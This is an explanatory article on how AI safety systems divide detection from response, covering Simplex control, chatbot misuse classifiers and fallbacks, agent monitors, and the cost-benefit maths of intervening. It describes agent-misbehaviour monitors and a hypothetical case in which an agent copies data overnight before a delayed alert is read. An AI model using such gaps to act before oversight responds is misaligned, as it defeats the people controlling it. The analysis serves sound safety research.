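# Separating detection from response in layered AI safety systems

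## What detection and response are, and how safety systems divide them

Safety systems for AI models, robots and vehicles have two jobs, detecting that something is going wrong and responding to it. One piece of software can do both, but engineers often give the jobs to separate components, and sometimes to separate teams or companies. A firm that runs a chatbot may train one model to spot dangerous conversations, write a rule that blocks some of them, and employ people to investigate the accounts behind the rest. Such a system is layered, meaning that it has a series of safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. Dividing the work lets engineers build and test each part separately, but it requires a handover between the parts, which can fail even when both parts work as designed.

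A classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) reads each of the chatbot's conversations and scores it. The classifier is the detector, the component, human or machine, that judges whether something is wrong. When the score passes a threshold, the classifier sends a message called the alarm. An alarm can be a single bit, or it can carry the score, a category and the offending passage. The responder decides what to do about the alarm, and it might be three lines of code, a second model or an employee. Its response repertoire is the set of actions it can take, such as letting the conversation continue, refusing, switching to a weaker model or closing the account.

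The interface between detector and responder consists of everything that passes between them, the timing of the alarm, and the assumptions built into each about the other. An interface can be bad even when every message arrives intact. For example, a classifier's developers might set a low threshold because they expect a person to read every alarm, while the responder is a rule that closes the account each time.

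### Four degrees of division

At one extreme, a single component handles both detection and response. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to withhold disallowed biological, chemical and cybersecurity content (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI, 2026). When the model refuses, the judgement and the action come from the same network in the same reply, and no alarm passes to any other component. Some robots now work this way too. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which one general-purpose model plans a robot's actions, monitors progress and revises its decisions when something goes wrong. Joining the functions is a design choice, since *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot's functions can share one model or be spread over several learned and engineered components.

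In a looser arrangement, an alarm triggers one fixed action. Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, works this way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its backup as a predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. Because the response is fixed, only the detector assesses the situation, and the threshold for raising the alarm is also the threshold for taking control from the pilot.

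An alarm no longer determines the action once a separate policy chooses among several responses. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold in the monitoring systems may go to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a manual one. The outcome can be extra monitoring, a stricter blocking configuration, a prompt to apply for a vetted-access programme, loss of the most advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, suspension or a ban. Two accounts that set off the same alarm can receive different responses, because the review uses other signals about each account and because practice varies by product.

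Finally, the alarm can go to a person or to another organisation. OpenAI's business customers can set up webhooks, which are automatic messages from one company's servers to another's, to alert their security teams when Astra may be acting outside its instructions. For one kind of request to its programming interface (API), OpenAI can send this alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation, because the requests carry no lasting identifier that the monitor could use to link them. If anyone stops the agent quickly in those cases, it will probably be the customer. A driverless car similarly alerts a person when it asks a remote employee for help.

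Astra by itself contains all four arrangements, since it also has classifiers whose alarm simply blocks a reply. Classifying each pair of detector and responder is therefore more useful than classifying a whole product.

### The Simplex architecture

The most thoroughly worked-out division comes from control engineering and predates today's AI. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described the Simplex architecture as 20 years old. Engineers first used it to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while the machines were running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces its later spread to security, deep learning and reinforcement learning. The problem throughout has been that the best-performing controller is too complicated to verify, so engineers can only verify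 one that performs worse.

The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller with a high-assurance controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) writes these as $C_p(x)$ and $C_a(x)$, where $x$ is the state of the machine, a list of numbers such as position and speed. A decision module $D$ checks $x$ and the action that $C_p$ proposes. If the action may lead to unsafe behaviour, $D$ gives control to $C_a$, then returns it to $C_p$ once the machine is safe and stable again. $C_a$ is thus a fallback, a simpler or safer mode that takes over when a detector classifies the normal system as unsafe.

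Some designs divide the decision module further. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* separates a monitor, which watches for violations of a safety boundary, from decision logic, which picks the controller whose command reaches the machine. The monitor is the detector, specifically a runtime monitor, which is a detector that watches a system while it operates. The decision logic and the safety controller together form the responder, which can either let the current controller continue or hand control to the safety controller.

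*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies the switching logic as the key challenge in the design. $D$ has to act before the machine is in danger, while $C_a$ can still keep it safe, so where the boundary should lie depends on what $C_a$ can do. For example, the clever controller can drive closer to an obstacle in a car with strong brakes than in one with weak brakes.

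The 2022 work shows one way to compute this for self-driving vehicles. At each step, the software computes the car's reachable set, meaning all the positions it could occupy over a short period if it carried out the complex controller's command. It also computes a reachable set for another vehicle, assuming that vehicle keeps its speed and direction. If the car's set overlaps an obstacle or the other vehicle's set, a safety controller built to avoid collisions takes over. Because the check relies on that assumption, it can miss a coming collision if the other vehicle swerves out of its computed set.

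*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim of Simplex as limiting the complex controller's authority, so that it acts only while the conditions for safety hold. Simplex does not make that controller trustworthy, so the guarantee depends on the safety controller and the decision module, which engineers traditionally certify in advance. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that both must also execute correctly in every control cycle, and that an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection.

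Certifying the backup controller in advance is demanding. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced this certification with run-time checks that require no knowledge of how either controller works internally. They proved the architecture safe, and in one case study it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural-network controllers occasionally output unsafe commands.

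### What follows a flag on a leading chatbot

Chatbot developers have built systems with the same structure, but without the proof. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes two stages of detection for cybersecurity misuse. A probe, which is a lightweight classifier that reads the model's internal activations rather than its text, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks cyber-related. A separate language model's judgment, combined with the probe's result, then determines whether to block the request. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. In Anthropic's own cyber tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

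This fallback protects differently from a Simplex safety controller. Nobody has verified Opus 4.8 for every conversation it might receive. It is safer because it can do less, which also makes it less useful to harmless users.

How many harmless users this affects depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the earlier Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model, accepting many false alarms so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. An August update cut biology fallbacks, which by then went to Opus 5, by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Across all topics, early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions.

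Either Anthropic or the customer can carry out the response. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows developers two ways to handle a block on the API. Anthropic's servers can switch the model, or the customer's own program can switch it using Anthropic's software kit.

Users also don't always learn that a detector fired. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Willison pointed out a passage in the original Fable 5 system card about requests on building frontier language models. Anthropic had chosen to limit the model's effectiveness on these requests invisibly, without switching to another model. The card appeared on June 9, and Anthropic revised its description of those safeguards on June 11, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Anthropic's help page now lists a narrow set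 of such tasks among the requests that trigger a fallback.

OpenAI's safety system for Astra has more branches. To prevent misuse, a fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Flagged content goes to a slower model, trained to reason about safety policy, which classifies the reply using a catalogue of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, another classifier reads Astra's activations as it writes. If a harmful passage seems to be coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check runs, then either blocks the reply or resumes it.

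A second monitor checks the agent's written reasoning and actions for misbehavior by the model itself, such as deleting files the user never asked it to touch. It can pause or end the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the task then stops on the API, while in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be asked to review the action before the agent continues. In that case, the user becomes the responder. The monitor runs alongside the agent without requiring approval for each action, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before it intervenes.

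Human staff act after the automated steps. Besides the manual account reviews, OpenAI has a monitor for its internal use of Astra that pages people who can stop a workload. Anthropic lists offline monitoring and investigation among its production safeguards.

Less information is public about these human steps. OpenAI's card summarises an internal Safeguards Report, which the company withholds, partly because the details could help attackers. In describing enforcement, OpenAI does not give its thresholds for escalating an account, the number of accounts that reached a human reviewer, or review times. Keeping thresholds secret is easy to justify, since an attacker who knew them could stay just below them. There is less reason to withhold totals such as the number of manual reviews in a quarter. Without such totals, an outsider can learn a fair amount about how well these companies detect misuse,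 but little about how quickly or consistently people act on it.

### Measuring a detector

Five quantities describe a detector. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chatbot holds 10,000 conversations in a day and would give dangerous help in 100 of them if nobody intervened. The failure prevalence, $p$, is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, here 1%. The detection rate, $h$, is the share of failing runs on which the classifier raises an alarm. It flags 90 of the 100, so $h$ is 90%. Machine-learning researchers also call this rate recall. The classifier also flags 198 of the 9,900 sound conversations, so the false-alarm rate, $f$, is 2%.

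The responder sees none of these rates directly. It sees 288 alarms, of which 90 are right. In general the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{ph}{ph+(1-p)f}$$

which comes to 31% here. With a prevalence of 0.1% the same classifier would be right in about 4% of its alarms. Its quality has not changed; there is simply less to find.

Real test results show the same pattern. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. The test counts refusals by the model as well as blocks, so it measures the whole safeguard. If 1% of requests were harmful, about 15% of Astra's refusals would be correct, compared with about 40% of Sol's.

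A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies. For example, if it scores 200 conversations at 0.8, about 160 of them should be harmful. If only 60 are, any responder that reads the score as a probability will overestimate the chance of harm.

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots $h$ against $f$ as the threshold moves. The area under it, called AUROC, measures how well the scores rank harmful conversations above harmless ones. It equals the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. If two harmful conversations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful conversation scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

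AUROC depends only on order. Halve all five scores and it is still 0.83, although the calibration may now be badly off.

### Interface failure

An interface failure occurs when the detector and responder each meet their own specification but together fail to prevent harm. The halved scores are an example. Suppose the chatbot's owner requires the classifier to have an AUROC of at least 0.8 and the responder to block every conversation that scores above 0.5. After an update halves the scores, the classifier still passes its test and the responder still follows its rule, but the highest score is now 0.45, so the responder blocks nothing.

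In a missed detection, by contrast, the classifier itself fails, for instance because a user has disguised a dangerous request well enough that it scores below the harmless ones. Better training data might help, but no change to the responder would. A response can also fail on its own, as when the classifier correctly raises an alarm and the rule calls for a block, but the server that should carry it out has crashed. The crashed safety controller in a Simplex system is another example. An engineer could find either kind of fault by testing the faulty part alone under the right conditions.

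An interface failure could arise in a real product when OpenAI sends an alert without pausing the work. For example, Astra could start copying data it has no permission to move while working for a customer overnight. The monitor would detect this and alert the customer within seconds. But if the customer's security team reads its alerts at nine in the morning, as its contract provides, the data would already be gone. OpenAI reports no such case, but each step is consistent with the arrangement it describes.

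Whether an event counts as an interface failure or a component failure depends on what the specifications require. If the contract had required someone to act within a minute, the security team would have breached it, and the event would count as an ordinary failure of the responder. But somebody first has to notice that the requirement is missing, and testing each part against its existing specification will not reveal that.

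The outcome alone does not reveal the cause either. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late, and distinguishing these causes requires evidence from the components involved. For the chatbot, that evidence would be the score, the time of the alarm and what the responder did with it. Some of this evidence may be missing when someone investigates. OpenAI notes that it cannot always explain in detail why the monitor paused or ended a conversation, because it has committed not to retain certain customers' data.

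## When acting on an alarm does more harm than good

A good detector and a working responder can fail together simply because the response costs more than it saves. Let $q$ be the chance that harm will follow, given that the detector has raised an alarm. Let $B$ be the benefit of responding when the alarm is right, and $C$ the cost of responding when it is wrong. On average a response gains $qB$ and loses $(1-q)C$, so it pays when $qB > (1-q)C$, or

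$$q > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If $B$ equals $C$, the responder should act once harm is more likely than not. If $B$ is nine times $C$, a 10% chance is enough.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule to donated kidneys. A model estimates whether a kidney should stay in the standard allocation sequence or leave it. Wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence carries a penalty of 1 and wrongly moving it carries a penalty of $\beta$, so the best threshold is $1/(1+\beta)$. As $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 9, the range covered in the paper, the threshold falls from 91% to 10%, while the model's estimates stay the same.

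Here $q$ is the share of alarms that are correct, so it is low when harm is rare. Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's conversations would cause harm, and its classifier has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of 100,000 conversations, the classifier flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. So $q$ is 95/1,094, or about 8.7%, and responding does more good than harm only if $B$ is more than about 10.5 times $C$.

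### One alarm can justify a review but not a shutdown

$B$ and $C$ depend on the response, so one response to an alarm can be worthwhile when another is not. Using invented prices, suppose that preventing a harmful conversation is worth \$500, closing an innocent user's account costs \$100, and a reviewer's time costs \$2 per alarm. Closing all 1,094 flagged accounts would save \$47,500 and cost \$99,900, a net loss of \$52,400. If a reviewer read every flagged conversation first and always judged correctly, the reviews would cost \$2,188 and the chatbot's owner would have a net gain of \$45,312.

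With three options, the rule gives two cut-offs. Letting a conversation continue has an expected cost of \$500 times $q$, closing the account has an expected cost of \$100 times $1-q$, and a review costs \$2 either way. It is cheapest to do nothing when $q$ is below 0.4%, to close the account without review when $q$ is above 98%, and to review everything in between. Reviewer mistakes would narrow the range where review is cheapest, but 8.7% is far from either cut-off.

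*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a detector with two thresholds. Conversations that score between them go from a probe that uses little compute to a language model that uses more. In the production system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, the first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system refused 0.05%. If the system had blocked everything the probe flagged, it would have refused about 110 times as many requests.

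A developer can also change what a false alarm costs the user. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. It does this only for biology, frontier-model development and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), the categories where its false-alarm rates were lowest as of September 2026. Anthropic warns cybersecurity users to expect high fallback rates, but it does not charge them for requests blocked at that stage.

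### When the response ruins sound runs

In these examples, a justified response always works and a needless one does a fixed amount of harm. We can't safely assume either for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent may ignore a correction it needs, or abandon a correct answer because of a needless correction.

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured both effects by running the same tasks with and without a critic, a small language model trained to predict at each step whether the run would fail. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (rollback) or let the action stand and added a warning to reconsider. It could intervene up to three times per run. The critic detected failures accurately, with an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen.

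Comparing the two runs of each task gives a two-by-two table. These are the counts for one set of 100 questions, with the model Qwen-3-8B as the agent:

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Fails alone** | 35 | 7 (recoveries) |
| **Succeeds alone** | 11 (disruptions) | 47 |

The critic rescued seven runs and ruined eleven, so the agent answered four fewer questions correctly. To generalise, let $p$ be the failure prevalence (here 42%), $r$ the recovery rate, meaning the share of failing runs that intervention rescues (7 of 42, or 17%), and $d$ the disruption rate, the share of successful runs that it ruins (11 of 58, or 19%). Then

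$$\text{change in success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

For these 100 questions, intervening helps only if the agent would fail more than 53% of the time on its own. It failed 42% of the time, so intervening would disrupt too many runs that would have succeeded.

The same critic had very different effects on different agents. On HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% correct to 38% with rollback, while GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3%. On GAIA, a set of harder assistant tasks, every version of the intervention made every model worse. Success rose only on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores at which the agents nearly always fail. There, the warnings raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

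Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one run, the agent was asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. It had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened, the agent began searching, and the search triggered another intervention. The agent ran out of steps without submitting an answer. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

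A better critic would not have helped much. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B scored 57% with no intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the system intervened equally often but at random. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that intervening only on runs that were going to fail, which would require a perfect detector, would have raised scores by just 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and keeping the better result would have raised them by 7 to 11, although that assumes someone can always tell which result is better.

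Their practical proposal is to measure $p$, $r$ and $d$ on a pilot of about 50 tasks before switching an intervention on. For Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, the pilot gave a failure prevalence of 89%, a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The threshold is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so the rule favours intervening. The predicted gain is

$$0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 \approx 0.045$$

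or 4.5 points. In the pilot itself rollback gained 4.7, but on the full set of 202 tasks the best statistically significant gain was the 2.8 points from warnings.

Fifty tasks provide little evidence for this decision. At those rates, they contain about five recoveries and three disruptions. The disruption rate comes from only about five successful runs, but its exact value hardly matters here. With so few successes to lose, intervention would still break even at a disruption rate of 97%. The recovery rate matters more, because the decision reverses if it falls below 7%, or about three recoveries in the pilot instead of five. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend a safety margin. They checked the pilot's prediction only on the benchmark it came from, and they expect estimates from question answering to transfer poorly to coding.

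I'd therefore use the pilot mainly to catch interventions that do a lot of damage, since it is a weak way to confirm small benefits.

### Whether the action fixes the failure

Rollbacks and warnings are crude responses, and a better one can make the same alarms worth acting on. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* with a monitor that stops coding agents when they seem likely to fail. The agents were fixing real software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. At the loosest setting, which allows the monitor to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, it would stop 388 of every 1,000 runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B. Of those 388 runs, 228 would have failed and 160 would have succeeded.

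If the agent then starts again from scratch, it recovers 46 of the 228 failing runs and loses 44 of the 160 sound ones, a net gain of two issues per 1,000. Wang and colleagues' alternative gives the new attempt access to the code edits from the stopped one, which the agent can use or discard. This recovers 66 runs and loses 14, a net gain of 52 per 1,000, and lifts the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. About 59% of the alarms are right in both cases, so the detector's accuracy cannot explain the difference. The alternative raises the agent's total token use by 44%, compared with 18% for starting from scratch.

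The study also confirms that the same response can help one agent and harm another. For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran an older method in which a stronger model gives the agent written feedback. This raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, the weaker agent, by 4.2 points but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2 points.

Shi and Assunção (2026) argue in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that the right response depends on why the run is failing. If the issue is too hard for almost any model, the system should stop or call a person. If the model is weak, a stronger one should take over. Retrying with the same model makes sense only after a bad run, when the model could have solved the issue but this attempt went wrong.

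A toy example illustrates the danger. An agent attempts 100 easy issues, of which it solves 90%, and 100 hard issues, of which it solves 10%. A detector that flags every hard issue catches 90 of the 100 failures and has an AUROC of 0.90. But if the agent restarts every flagged run, it can expect to solve ten of the hard issues, the same number as before. Retrying would usually have worked on the ten easy issues the agent failed, but the detector flagged none of them.

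Real detectors behaved much like this one. Shi and Assunção trained failure predictors on 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified. The predictors reached an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on the share of 16 other models that had failed the same issue reached 0.92. After accounting for the issue's difficulty and which model was running, the predictors' scores added nothing measurable. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) had already warned that, for this reason, an AUROC calculated across many tasks can misrepresent how suitable a predictor is for deciding when to intervene.

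Retrying could fix some failures. In a separate set of repeated runs, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. But current alarms do little to identify the runs worth retrying. Switching models would also leave many failures unfixed, since 45% of them were on issues that none of the seven models solved.

This evidence is partly indirect. Shi and Assunção did not restart agents after their own alarms, and they cite the tiny gain Wang and colleagues got by restarting from scratch as consistent with their account. Their repeated runs also come from older Llama models. The gain of 5.2 points from restarting with saved edits suggests that even an alarm that mostly tracks difficulty can be worth acting on if the response preserves enough good work. Shi and Assunção's recommendation to judge an alarm by whether the action it triggers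 fixes the failure, and to compare actions that use the same number of attempts, is still sound.

An alarm can be correct and still call for no action. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from intermediate points of failed runs to estimate the chance of success at each step. At 66% of the steps that judges had marked as the "first mistake", that chance did not drop. The newest AI judges also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs in one case and in all ten in another. Agents often make mistakes and recover unaided, so a responder that steps in at every mistake will interrupt many runs that would have succeeded.

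Web research agents show the same pattern. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence at every step. When they treated confidence below 90% at the halfway point as an alarm, 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs. The agents were still changing direction, so low confidence in one line of search was a poor predictor of whether the final answer would be wrong. For the same number of steps, restarting after a low-confidence final answer worked better than making the agent reconsider midway. Waiting for the final answer is an option only where a wrong result does no damage before someone checks it.

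At the other extreme, a detector may fire without leading to a useful response. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In a third of them, something detected the fault, but the response never removed it. Because the sample contained only failures, it excluded any run that a good response had saved, so the overall recovery rate could be above zero.

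### Counting harms instead of failed tasks

One objection is that these experiments count completed tasks, while a safety system exists to prevent harms far worse than an interruption. Ruining eleven correct answers to fix seven wrong ones does more harm than good, but it is worth interrupting eleven harmless chats to stop seven people from getting help with a weapon.

The formula can take this into account. Let a prevented harm be worth $w$ times what a ruined sound run costs. Intervention then pays when $p\,r\,w > (1-p)\,d$, or

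$$w > \frac{(1-p)\,d}{p\,r}$$

For the 100 questions in the table, $w$ needs to exceed only 11/7, or about 1.6. Even MiniMax's collapse would be acceptable at a weight above about 7, assuming the critic rescued 12% of its failing runs, the rate that Vasudev and colleagues report for that model. At that rate, the critic made about 4 recoveries and 30 disruptions per 100 questions. Preventing one safety harm is often worth more than seven disruptions, so the objection is right that these results do not show safety interventions are a mistake.

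But serious harms are usually much rarer than failed tasks, which raises the break-even weight. With the same recovery and disruption rates as in the table, a prevalence of 0.1% raises it from 1.6 to about 1,140. A detector for rare harms therefore needs a far lower false-alarm rate than Vasudev and colleagues' critic, which intervened at least three times in 78 of those 100 runs. If every justified response to the classifier from the start of this section worked and every needless one ruined a sound run, $r$ would be 95%, $d$ would be 1%, and the break-even weight would be 10.5. This matches the earlier figure because the two rules are equivalent. If justified responses worked only a tenth of the time, the break-even weight would be 105, and if they never worked, no weight would be large enough to justify acting.

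Safety also changes what counts as a recovery. In the agent experiments, a run that stops without an answer is a failure, but if the agent was about to delete a customer's records, stopping is a complete success. Recovery rates for stopping a harmful action could therefore be much higher than the 12% to 25% that Vasudev and colleagues found for getting an agent back on course. But a needless response can also do serious harm, for example if it halts an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records. In that case $w$ may be close to 1 even though the stakes are high. Developers would most want to know the recovery and disruption rates for actual safety harms, which none of these experiments measured.

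Anthropic made this kind of decision when it broadly blocked biology requests on Fable 5. It justified the block by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, even though the block includes a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign. A high $B$ supports this choice, as does a low $C$, since the fallback gives most blocked users an answer.

The weakness of this reasoning is that nobody knows $B$ very well. If $B$ is a million, meaning that preventing one catastrophe is worth a million needless fallbacks, the system should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Hardly any detector can estimate chances that small, so the decision to block depends mostly on the value chosen for $B$. Better detection can still reduce needless fallbacks without settling what $B$ should be, as Anthropic's August update to the classifier did.

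### When the response changes after the threshold is set

Developers often set a detector's threshold by fixing its false-alarm rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for instance, focuses on the probability that a monitor flags a safe text. This rate is convenient because a team can measure it on safe examples alone, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect how common harm is or how much damage the response will do.

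Suppose one team sets the chatbot's false-alarm rate at 1% while reviewers read every alarm. A year later, another team replaces the reviewers with a rule that closes each flagged account. At the earlier prices, a gain of about \$45,300 per 100,000 conversations becomes a loss of \$52,400. The classifier still has its 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, and the new rule closes accounts as designed, so the failure is in the interface between detection and response.

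The first team would have to cut its false-alarm rate to below 0.48% for automatic closure to break even at the same detection rate. In practice, a stricter threshold also misses more harm. If it lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.2% and the detection rate to 80%, closing accounts would gain about \$20,000.

The opposite change causes a loss that is harder to notice. If the owner later brings the reviewers back but keeps the strict threshold, the classifier misses 20 harmful conversations instead of the 5 it used to miss. Catching the other 15 would be worth \$7,500 and would cost about \$1,600 in extra reviewing. Nobody is likely to complain, because users see fewer false alarms and the missed conversations don't trigger any.

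Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the false-alarm rate to fit the response. They used 5% when the aim was to stop failing runs and save computing. They found that this caught too few runs for restarts to be useful, so they tested restarts at 10% and 25%. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) put the break-even false-alarm rate for an ideal detector at 2.0–3.3%, so even 5% is too high for robots that must stop and reset.

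Replacing the monitored model can upset the balance too. Vasudev and colleagues kept the 60% threshold but recalibrated their critic separately for each agent, which cut interventions by 71% for GLM-4.7 and by 3% for MiniMax. A team that reused the threshold for a new model and expected the same alarm rate could be badly wrong.

In June 2026, an outcry led Anthropic to replace its invisible limits on frontier-model requests with a visible fallback. It had expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic explained in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. It said an invisible one could target requests more narrowly, with very few false alarms, and be released sooner. The new response required a different detector because each visible fallback shows an attacker which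 requests the classifier catches. Anthropic apologised for the original choice. By September it listed frontier-model development among the categories with its lowest false-alarm rates, so making the response visible does not seem to have forced it to accept many more false alarms.

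## What an alarm must tell the component that responds

Even a well-chosen threshold is of little use if the alarm omits information the responder needs. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI agents that are struggling with a task. A monitor gives each a failure score of 0.82. A stronger model could rescue the first agent by taking over now. The second agent's task can no longer succeed, whoever takes over, so the best response is to quit rather than spend resources on a handover. A responder that sees only the score has to treat both agents the same way.

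### When a signal is sufficient

A signal is sufficient for a decision if a rule that uses only the signal can always choose a best response. The signal must distinguish situations that call for different responses, but it can leave out any other detail about what the agent has done. If the only options are to continue or intervene, one bit is enough, as long as it indicates which option is better.

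Let $s$ be the agent's situation, $g(s)$ the signal the responder receives, and $U_a(s)$ the average value of response $a$ in that situation, after costs. A fully informed responder can pick the best $a$ for every $s$. A responder that sees only $g(s)$ must use one response for all the situations that share a signal. The value lost is

$$\text{Gap}(g) = E\big[\max_a U_a(s)\big] - E\big[\max_a E[U_a(s) \mid g(s)]\big]$$

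where $E$ is an average over situations. The gap is zero exactly when the signal is sufficient.

For the two agents, suppose a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, and that a handover subtracts 0.05. Handing over is then worth 0.95 for the first agent and −1.05 for the second. If the two kinds of situation are equally common, a fully informed responder hands over in the first, quits in the second and averages 0.475. A responder that receives only the score averages −0.05 if it always hands over and 0 if it always quits, so even its better option averages 0.475 less than the informed responder. If nine in ten situations with that score were like the first, always handing over would average 0.75, and the gap between the two responders would shrink to 0.105.

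More accurate failure prediction might not close the gap. Zhang and colleagues simulated 50,000 situations in which some hard cases were recoverable and others were not. Even when they based the response on the true chance of failure instead of an estimate, the best rule they could build chose the wrong response in 18% of situations.

### What recalibration cannot restore

When a score leads to bad decisions, an obvious remedy is to recalibrate it. Recalibration would fix the problem in the earlier example, where a chatbot's scores had halved, because the responder compared them with a fixed number.

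Recalibration usually stretches or squeezes the scale without changing the order of the scores. If 0.82 becomes 0.6, it becomes 0.6 for both agents. Thresholds on the new scale can therefore pick out the same groups of situations as thresholds on the old one, and no others. If $T$ is a strictly increasing function, then $T(g(s)) > T(t)$ exactly when $g(s) > t$.

Zhang and colleagues checked this on agents' stated confidence in their own work. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to probabilities, cut the calibration error (roughly the average difference between predicted and actual frequencies) from 0.463 to 0.006, but the quality of the resulting decisions did not change. Isotonic regression, another standard method, can give the same value to scores that used to differ. It made decisions worse when applied to a separate failure score, because the responder could no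 longer tell some situations apart.

### Trying every response from the same point

Ordinary records don't show how much a signal leaves out, because each contains the result of only one response. If an agent continued and failed, nobody knows whether a handover would have prevented the failure. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by replaying agents to the same point in a task and trying each response from there.

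Zhang and colleagues ran most of their experiments in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, with two small language models as agents. At each point, the agent could continue, hand over to an expert planner built into the simulation, or quit. They scored each decision rule by its regret, which is how much less its chosen response earned than the best one available. A rule that responded to a predicted chance of failure had a regret of 0.506. Its regret was still 0.275 when the thresholds were picked in hindsight from the test results, so badly placed thresholds explain only part of the loss.

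A high failure score was not enough to choose between handing over and quitting. Among situations scoring above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds were mixed together all along the scale.

The most informative comparison changed only what the detector learned to predict. It kept the same 26 facts about the agent's progress, the same type of model and the same method of choosing thresholds.

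| What the detector learned to predict | Regret |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.513 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| Whether a handover would succeed | 0.124 |
| The value of a handover minus the value of continuing | 0.152 |
| The value of a handover | 0.094 |
| The value of a handover and the value of continuing, as two numbers | 0.069 |

Replacing the first training target with the value of a handover removed about four-fifths of the regret, even though the alarm was still a single number. The detector already had most of the information it needed, but it had been trained to output the wrong summary of it.

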